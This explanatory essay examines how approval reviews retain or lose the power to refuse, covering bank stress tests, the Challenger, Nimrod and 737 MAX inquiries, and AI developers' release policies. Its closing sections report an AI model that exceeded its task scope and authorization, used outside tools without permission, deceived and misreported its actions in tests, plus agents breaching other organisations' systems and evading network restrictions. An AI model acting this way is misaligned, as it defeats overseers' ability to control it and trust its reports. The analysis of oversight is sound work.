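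The pass-or-fail label can have supplied only a small part of what markets learned. In the American test, ten banks fell short and nine didn't, so the label had an entropy of almost 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no verdict can have. In the 2011 European test, eight of 90 banks failed, so the label had an entropy of 0.43 bits. The European Banking Authority also sorted the banks' capital ratios into ten ranges, from under 2% to over 10%. A bank's range could convey up to 2.85 bits, more than six times as much as the label. These figures are upper limits, and a high range didn't guarantee that a bank was safe, since Dexia was in the highest one and needed a rescue later that year.

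Readers can also use the details to run a different test. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and finishes the official scenario with €7 billion of capital, so it passes comfortably at 7%. It has disclosed €6 billion of Greek government bonds, on which the official scenario assumed no loss. An investor who expects those bonds to lose half their value can subtract €3 billion and see that the bank would finish at 4%, below the pass mark. The investor couldn't do this knowing only that the bank had passed. The details are best thought of as part of the verdict, like the conditions and reasons attached to an approval.

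It is less clear that investors did this in July 2011. Petrella and Resti found that banks' holdings of government debt were related to their share-price reactions before, but not after, controlling for other variables. The holdings may no longer have been much of a surprise, because the 2010 test had published similar figures.

### When a test reveals too much

Although details are useful, supervisors may have reason not to publish all of them, because publishing information can destroy people's opportunities to share risks. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, and Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner have modelled it for stress tests.

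In a simplified version, ten banks must each raise $7 billion today by selling a portfolio of loans. A good portfolio is worth $12 billion and a bad one $4 billion, but only the supervisor knows which is which. If five portfolios are good, buyers will pay the average value of $8 billion for any of them, and every bank survives. If the supervisor publishes what it knows, the five bad portfolios sell for $4 billion each and those banks fail. The disclosure doesn't make buyers better off, because they were already paying a fair price on average.

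Secrecy stops working if investors are more pessimistic. Suppose only three of the ten portfolios are good. The average is then $6.4 billion, and without more information no bank can raise the $7 billion it needs. Passing all ten wouldn't help, because the price would stay at $6.4 billion. Full disclosure would save only the three good banks, but the supervisor could save eight by passing those three and five of the seven bad ones, since the portfolios of the banks that passed would average exactly $7 billion.

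The stress test works the same way as the prosecutor's investigation, but for a better purpose. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which is just enough. The supervisor has to fail two banks to reach that ratio, and buyers have to believe that it would.

A government with money to spend can avoid the dilemma. With five good banks and five bad ones, full disclosure leaves the bad ones $3 billion short each, so a promise of $15 billion lets the supervisor publish everything without any bank failing. The American supervisors had such a promise from the Treasury. The European Central Bank's *ECB welcomes the publication of the EU-wide stress-testing exercise* also mentions a commitment by national authorities to recapitalise banks that fell short. That commitment was only as reliable as each government's own credit, and Ireland's was about to run out.

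Another reply is that banks prepare differently when they know supervisors will publish the results. The model treats portfolio quality as fixed, but Europe's banks raised €50 billion before the 2011 deadline. The Hirshleifer effect is a better argument against a surprise announcement than against one that banks have months to prepare for.

Publishing the test itself in advance carries a different risk. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* raises the concern that banks would arrange their balance sheets on the test date to suit the supervisors' scenarios and models. When that article appeared, the Federal Reserve published its scenarios only after the banks' positions were fixed, and it did not disclose its models. If a bank knows which risks a model overlooks, it can take those risks and still pass, so investors learn very little from its pass. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve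 nonetheless proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment before using them.

### When every bank passes

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve tested 22 banks and found that all of them would stay above the minimum capital ratio. The European Banking Authority tested 64 banks that summer but did not pass or fail them, because it had dropped its pass mark in 2016.

A bank could still fall below the American minimum, but the test's main consequence since 2020 has been that the Federal Reserve uses it to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. Suppose one bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 10% in the scenario and another's falls from 11% to 5%. Both pass because they stay above the 4.5% minimum, but the first now needs an extra buffer of about 3% of its risk-weighted assets and the second about 6%, before a further allowance for dividends. Only the numbers distinguish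 the two banks. When the European Central Bank described how to do an event study of a recent test, it likewise compared share-price reactions with banks' projected capital ratios rather than with passes and failures.

When every bank passes a stress test, the result can be good news about all of them, even though investors can't learn from it which bank is stronger. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that the industry is weak. If the test would fail at least one bank 80% of the time in a weak industry, and would pass every bank in a strong one, a universal pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If the supervisors would have softened the scenario until every bank passed, the chance stays at 10%.

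## How reviews lose the power to refuse: findings of accident inquiries

A reviewer can lose the power to refuse without anyone changing the rules. Outsiders seldom see this happen, but after a serious accident, investigators can read the files, question everyone involved, and sometimes reconstruct an approval hour by hour. One of the best-documented cases is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

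### A veto given up in half an hour

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. If a seal failed, hot gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

Before each shuttle flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA managers then reviewed the certificates. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of the problem in Thiokol's certificate for Challenger's last flight, or in several inches of paper from the reviews that followed.

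On 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would drop to around 22°F overnight. Cold stiffens rubber, so they feared the O-rings would seal too slowly. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had leaked past some of the primary O-rings. In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

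Two managers from Marshall objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a deputy director, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. So at about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol could veto the launch simply by repeating its recommendation.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

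Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

### Proving that it would fail

When the commission asked Lund why he had changed his mind, he said that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly also testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of them hadn't.

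The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In an invented example, 90 of 100 launches are safe and 10 are dangerous. Engineers can prove that 60 of the safe ones are safe and 2 of the dangerous ones are dangerous, but they can't settle the other 38.

| Rule | Launches that go ahead | Dangerous launches that go ahead | Safe launches held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch unless someone proves it is dangerous | 98 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
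| Launch only if someone proves it is safe | 60 | 0 of 10 | 30 of 90 |

The engineers have the same information in both rows. Under the first rule, *q* is 80%, and an approval raises the chance that a launch is safe only from 90% to 92%. Under the second rule, approval guarantees safety, but a third of the safe launches have to wait.

Mulloy testified that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joints, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights, and that with a 53-degree limit NASA might not be able to launch until April. His concern was reasonable, but 24 flights without a loss couldn't rule out a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight, and none of those flights had launched in weather as cold as that expected for this one.

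On a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or later. That delay would have been much less disruptive than the general temperature limit the engineers were defending by the evening, which would have affected every winter launch.

The same launch team had called off the previous day's attempt because of crosswinds. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that if a 53-degree limit had been in the written launch criteria, he wouldn't have launched below it. A written limit doesn't always stop a launch, though. The weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters was outside the written limits that night, but those limits were only advisory, and NASA decided to go ahead.

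### When a "maybe" counts as a yes

Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, had a separate worry on the morning of the launch. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and nobody knew where it would go when the engines fired. A Rockwell vice president told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly.

NASA's managers did not take Rockwell's position as a refusal. One of them said later that it hadn't come across like Rockwell's normal "no-go". Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, recalled that Rockwell hadn't asked or insisted that NASA not launch. The commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous. It found that the ice did not cause the accident, but still thought the decision to launch questionable. Rockwell had withheld its approval, but this did not stop the launch because the countdown would continue unless someone gave a clear no.

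Aldrich, Thomas and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, all had the authority to stop the launch, but they testified that they had known nothing about Thiokol's objections. A manager at Marshall had decided not to pass them on, and Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level. A reviewer in this position may wrongly believe he can still refuse, and may delegate carelessly because he expects to catch any mistakes at the end.

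At about 5 a.m., staff told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. They also showed him the company's signed recommendation to launch, and he didn't pass on the news of the earlier objection. He told the commission he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were opposed. He might have, but he said this a month after the accident, when it was easy to say.

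### Vaughan's account

The commission blamed a flawed decision process and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as an example of misconduct, but after reading the records she came to see it as a mistake that people made while following the rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

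One of Vaughan's examples is the *launch constraint*, a formal status NASA gave to serious safety problems. Marshall put one on the boosters in 1985 after severe O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it before six flights in a row. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that at NASA a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done this review and justified an exception. On her account, Mulloy had followed the procedure each time.

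She also found that engineers and managers had reached most of these decisions together. When they found damage to the O-rings after a flight, they treated it as a warning, analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable, and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later worse damage. Boisjoly himself had considered the boosters an acceptable risk before the night of the conference call.

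The higher reviews didn't interrupt this pattern. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts. By the time the case reached the top, Vaughan writes, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the doubts and contradictory data. The senior reviewers were free to refuse, but nothing they saw gave them a reason to.

Vaughan's account is strongest on the years before the accident, where it explains why experienced people weren't alarmed by damage that looks terrifying in hindsight. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers dropped their own recommendation half an hour after an important customer had criticised it. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and that the private discussion had brought up a reassuring test in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Vaughan's account is compatible with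 customer pressure having mattered, since pressure works better on people who have already accepted a slightly smaller risk many times.

The remedy depends on whether NASA's managers or its routine was at fault for the Challenger launch. NASA could replace the managers, but if the routine was at fault, new managers would probably repeat it. In 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Investigators found that NASA had come to treat foam damage as normal, much as it had treated O-ring damage before the Challenger accident.

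### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the work took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost over £400,000.

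In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a "tickbox" exercise, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

In the extreme case, Bayes' rule implies that someone who starts out 100% sure that an aircraft is safe will stay 100% sure whatever evidence they see. The people writing the safety case weren't quite that certain, but they didn't look very hard for reasons to change their minds. Haddon-Cave called the work "archaeological", and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to collect old documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps.

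BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company did not tell the ministry's team this when the team came to sign off the work. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the Nimrod aircraft XV230 was among those left unresolved. To make up for the missing information, an independent adviser would have had to ask to see the list.

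A refusal would also have been awkward. The air force was already flying the Nimrods while the safety case was being written, so a negative finding would have meant grounding or restricting them. The ministry was short of money too. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes a goal of cutting the military logistics organisation's costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006.

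The ministry had options short of grounding the fleet. After the accident it stopped refuelling Nimrods in mid-air and inspected their systems more thoroughly, and in 2009 the defence secretary said he was certain the aircraft remained safe to fly, according to Wired-GOV. The ministry could have taken the same measures before the accident if anyone had understood why they were needed.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator set up after his review, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one. A new name probably wouldn't have achieved much by itself. The UK Ministry of Defence now has a procedure for safety cases with a section on what to do if the conclusion is that the system is not safe enough, which may be more useful.

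### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had long relied on such *authorised representatives*, partly because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself.

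The FAA relies on authorised representatives to find problems, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides on their promotions, so their two roles can conflict. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of how this worked, though only the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it.

At least one representative did object. Business Jet Traveler reports the committee's finding that the representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. The objection reached people with a reason to dismiss it, but not the regulator.

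Other representatives may have kept quiet. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of them may have been mistaken, but even a mistaken fear of consequences may keep someone from objecting.

Boeing also influenced which questions the FAA asked. If the company had presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might have examined it more closely and required pilots to train in a simulator. CBS News reports that simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said Boeing staff agreed at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company. He said the FAA received a huge amount of data, but Boeing never pointed out that the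 system was new.

The FAA's own specialists couldn't always refuse either. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The best-known of these disputes concerned other matters, such as protecting the rudder cables from engine debris, so they don't explain why the FAA missed the danger in MCAS. But they suggest that moving all the reviewers from Boeing to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem.

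### Projects that nobody stops

Product development has a similar problem. Many companies use a method devised by Robert Cooper, a Canadian management researcher, which divides a project into stages separated by *gates*. At each gate, senior managers are supposed to decide whether to continue the project or kill it. Cooper complains that managers at many companies rarely kill a project once it is under way.

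Companies often skipped some gates altogether. In 1986 Cooper and Elko Kleinschmidt published a study of 252 new-product projects at 123 firms. About 37% of the projects had no business analysis before development, and about 65% had none just before launch, the last point at which managers could have avoided the cost of launching a bad product. These figures count missing reviews and don't show how often reviews ended in refusal. Cooper's broader claim about toothless gates relies heavily on managers' opinions of their own companies.

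Reviews may lose the power to refuse when there is enough money for every project. Suppose a company has ten projects and can fund them all. Stopping one disappoints its team and helps nobody else at the review. If the company can fund only six, every weak project that continues takes money from a better one, whose supporters then have a reason to object. Cooper recommends making projects compete for resources in roughly this way. Like any quota, this may also stop sound projects in a year when there are many of them.

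### Conditions for a working power to refuse

These cases support seven conditions, though none of them proves that a condition is strictly necessary.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Without a clear yes, the proposal stops | Rockwell's "cannot assure" did not stop the countdown, and Nimrods kept flying while their safety case was unfinished |
| The proposer has to show that the proposal is sound | Thiokol dropped its objection when it couldn't prove that the seals would fail |
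| The criteria exist before the case comes up | NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, so the engineers' limit looked improvised |
| The reviewer can change the schedule | Mulloy treated a possible delay until April as a reason to doubt the engineers' limit |
| The reviewer doesn't depend on the proposer | Boeing employed the people who certified its aircraft |
| Objectors have protection and a way to reach someone outside | A representative's concerns about the 737 MAX stayed within Boeing |
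| There is an affordable alternative to yes | Waiting until the afternoon would have cost NASA far less than waiting until spring |

Reviewer independence has the best evidence, from the randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat. It also matters for AI developers, who review their own models. But QinetiQ was nominally independent of BAE Systems and still didn't stop a bad safety case. An independent reviewer also needs information that the proposer may prefer not to share.

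Fixed criteria can also cause trouble if compliance is all that counts, because a reviewer who notices a new danger may have no accepted grounds for refusing. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the certification rules. Criteria work best when failing to meet one is enough for a refusal, but reviewers can also refuse for reasons nobody anticipated.

The default and the burden of proof seem to be the most important conditions in these cases, because they determine what happens when the experts aren't sure. But a reviewer who applies a strict burden of proof and has no practical way to delay will be under constant pressure to relax that burden. Small refusals, such as a few hours' wait or a ban on refuelling in mid-air, are easier to keep available than grounding a whole fleet.

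### Looking only at disasters

Accident inquiries begin with failures, so they can't show how often the same conditions lead to good results. Suppose investigators find that schedule pressure was present in 90% of accidents. If it was also present in 85% of safe flights, its likelihood ratio as a sign of trouble is only about 1.06.

During the Challenger inquiry, Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in NASA's charts for the boosters, and compared the decisions to fly to Russian roulette. The commission had looked only at the boosters' charts. Vaughan found the same words in charts for other parts of the shuttle throughout the programme, because engineers had to assess any remaining risks before every flight. The phrase therefore didn't distinguish the part that failed from parts that worked.

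Investigators also know the outcome when they read the files, so they notice the warnings that came true and may never notice similar warnings about things that went well. Vaughan found that Boisjoly's memo warning of "catastrophe" had sounded less alarming at the time, because "catastrophe" was an official category that applied to more than 700 other shuttle parts.

Successful refusals rarely lead to an inquiry. If Thiokol had kept to its recommendation not to launch, the record would probably have shown another weather delay, and Mulloy might have gone on believing that the engineers had delayed a launch for nothing. Refusals can even make things worse. NASA called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, which moved it to a much colder morning.

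That decision shows that NASA could refuse to launch, and the remark about Rockwell's normal "no-go" implies that the contractor had refused before. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash, and the Ministry of Defence restricted the Nimrod after losing one. So none of these bodies always gave the same answer. But NASA could stop a launch more easily for wind than for a doubt about rubber that nobody could quantify, and the FAA and the Ministry of Defence acted after people had died. A past refusal is better evidence that a reviewer would refuse in a new case if the reasons were as uncertain, and refusing was as disruptive, as in the new case.

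## Release decisions at AI developers

The leading AI companies employ both the people who build a model and the people who decide whether to release it. Boeing was in much the same position when its own staff certified the 737 MAX. AI developers try to compensate for this conflict of interest by publishing rules for the release decision in advance.

Staff test the model, compare the results with the company's thresholds, and add safeguards if the model has crossed one. Senior managers then approve the release, delay it or ask for more work. Some tests measure *capability*, meaning what a model can do if asked, such as plan a cyberattack. Others measure *alignment*, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, for example whether it keeps to its instructions and reports honestly on what it did.

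### What OpenAI's framework forbids

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

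| Test result | What OpenAI must do before release | What OpenAI must do during development |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| High | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Have security controls |
| Critical | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Have safeguards here too, and halt development until it has specified them |

None of these results forbids release outright. A bad result adds conditions, and release then depends on whether someone judges that the company has met them. The halt at Critical is stricter than a ban on release, but it ends once OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

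The framework leaves a lot of room for that judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and says it is very unclear what level of assurance about misuse would be enough. The same critic thinks the stakes are fairly low for models used through OpenAI's own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for harms that start small, but less reassuring for a model that is already at the Critical level.

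At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but it has no veto, because the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported when the framework came out. OpenAI has since decided that the framework is out of date. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

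### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives the company's reason, which is that the risk to the world depends on all the developers together. If one paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

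Suppose five companies each sell an unsafe model, and each model accounts for 2 percentage points of a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one company withdraws its model and its customers do without, the risk falls to 8%. If the customers switch to the other four companies, the company loses its business and the risk stays near 10%. If all five companies expect this and keep selling, the risk stays at 10%, although it would be zero if they all withdrew their models.

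The argument also changes what an approval means. Under the old policy, an approval was supposed to mean that Anthropic considered the risk from its model acceptable. Under the new one, it may mean only that the model adds little to the risk that other companies already impose. Someone who wants to know whether the model is safe learns less from the new kind of approval, even if the company's assessment is honest. Anthropic has promised, though, to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

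Hardly any test result now obliges Anthropic to refuse. The policy lists four capability thresholds, with the measures Anthropic plans to take at each and the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. It won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. There are two sets of circumstances in which it makes firmer promises:

- If Anthropic is confident that its main competitors are following the recommendations, it aims to stay in line with them too.
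- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

The second promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the delay by catching up, though nothing about Anthropic's model would have changed.

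The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on releases and on whether the risk assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve it. This rule is useful because it adds reviewers where the standard is weakest. But the assessments come out every three to six months, not with every release. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

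### What the critics say about the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many of them now expected some effort from the company, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that the old text had clearly presented the policy as unconditional.

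Anthropic had made such a change before. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised.

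The text did change a great deal, as the critics say, but it is less clear how much protection the old version gave. The board could amend it, so the pledge could only work as a commitment if breaking it would harm Anthropic more than keeping it. Anthropic dropped the pledge before ever having to act on it, and the consequences were some angry posts and bad press, so the pledge may not have bound the company very tightly.

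Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, as it clarified in an April update to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But outsiders can no longer predict from the text when a pause should happen and check whether it does, so they have to wait and see what the company does.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its task and its authorization, or on how it reported its work to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

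Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the model also did badly on tests of instruction-following. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it would use outside tools and services without asking permission, sometimes even when this could be unsafe.

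The model was otherwise better than its predecessor, more capable at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use, but one trained to get past obstacles may also get past those its user put there on purpose.

Neither failure corresponds to a High or Critical threshold in the 2025 framework, which covers what models can do for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The framework mentions deception only among the topics for further study, as one way a model might undermine its safeguards. If OpenAI found deception in a model at High or Critical, it would have to show that the safeguards still held. OpenAI therefore seems to have refused the release on a standard outside its published thresholds. This shows that the company can refuse for reasons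 its rules don't list, which is good in a reviewer, but it also means that outsiders can't see where the standard is set.

OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so customers still had a recent model. According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to keep the new model's base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use further training that rewards the right behaviour. The decision was therefore closer to a request for revision than to a final refusal.

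Revising a model after it fails a test can teach it to pass that test without fixing the fault. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model on the tests where a problem showed up doesn't necessarily deal with the underlying cause. He said OpenAI therefore needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Repetition alone can also lead to a wrong approval, because each new version gives an unsound model another chance to pass.

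The decision also covered only public release. ITPro noted that the incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers, and that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Refusing to release a model doesn't prevent harm it causes before release. OpenAI had separately suspended training of its most powerful models after one got around network restrictions during a test, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that this was a different model.

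### What one refusal implies about the approvals

A single refusal proves that OpenAI doesn't approve every proposed release. How much it should change an observer's trust in OpenAI's approvals depends on what the observer believed before. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to approve everything or to approve 95% of sound proposals and 50% of unsound ones. If 80% of proposed releases are sound, the observer should be 83.9% confident that an approved model is sound. If OpenAI then refuses a different model, the observer can rule out the first possibility, and confidence in the approved model should rise to 88.4%.

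That gain of about 4.5 percentage points holds only if OpenAI was the same kind of reviewer throughout, and it may have become stricter during 2026. By September its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, it had targeted or breached government sites in the United States and Australia, and Florida was suing it. A refusal under those conditions is decent evidence about the approvals that came soon after, but much weaker evidence about its 2025 releases or about what the company will do once the pressure has eased.

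An agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work is bad for the customer who pays for it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Customers complain about such faults, so the company had a commercial reason to refuse. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the company would handle other dangers. Customers may never notice that a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, so the company has less commercial reason to refuse a release over that risk.

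OpenAI may also have had other motives. Releasing a more deceptive model during a lawsuit would have been a legal risk, and the company's chief executive had just joined calls for slower development. The safety concerns may still have been real, but a company with little interest in safety might have made the same decision, so the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's interest in safety.

In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the refusal after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier that day. Without that report, the public could easily have learned of the refusal later or not at all. Other models may have failed without anyone outside the company finding out, or there may have been no others. If others did fail, OpenAI is a stricter reviewer than its public record suggests, much as the surveillance court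 changed far more applications than its published statistics showed. A developer could settle this by publishing how many models it proposed for release each year and what happened to each, including those it sent back for more training.

Outsiders can infer a little about OpenAI's standard because GPT-6 Astra passed and GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse, did not. If OpenAI used the same standard for both, the pass mark is somewhere between them. Without the scores, though, they can't tell whether the older model passed comfortably. Baronchelli also pointed out that the information released didn't show how likely the newer model was to cause harm.

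### A model at the highest level, released with restrictions

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well, while it strengthened its safeguards. In September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical but still released it, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

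OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest threshold, then a few weeks later declined to release another because of faults for which it had published no threshold. These decisions are odd together but not necessarily inconsistent. A company can contain a dangerous skill by blocking certain requests or limiting who gets access, but a tendency to exceed instructions and then misreport it is harder to contain because the people monitoring the model need to know what it did.

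The restricted release is a conditional approval, in which OpenAI approved the model together with its safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99.9% of malicious requests and attackers make 10,000, about ten get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what attackers can do with those ten responses. At a model's most dangerous level, nearly all the information in an approval is therefore about the safeguards, and outsiders can learn more from a report on attempts to break them than from the fact that the model was released.

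Publishing a model's "Critical" label also warns outsiders about its capabilities, even when the developer approves the release. A hospital that hears GPT-6 Astra can attack well-defended systems has a reason to improve its own security, whether or not it trusts OpenAI's restrictions.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, its chief executive announced a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down, but still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He also believed that AI could be built safely, and wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

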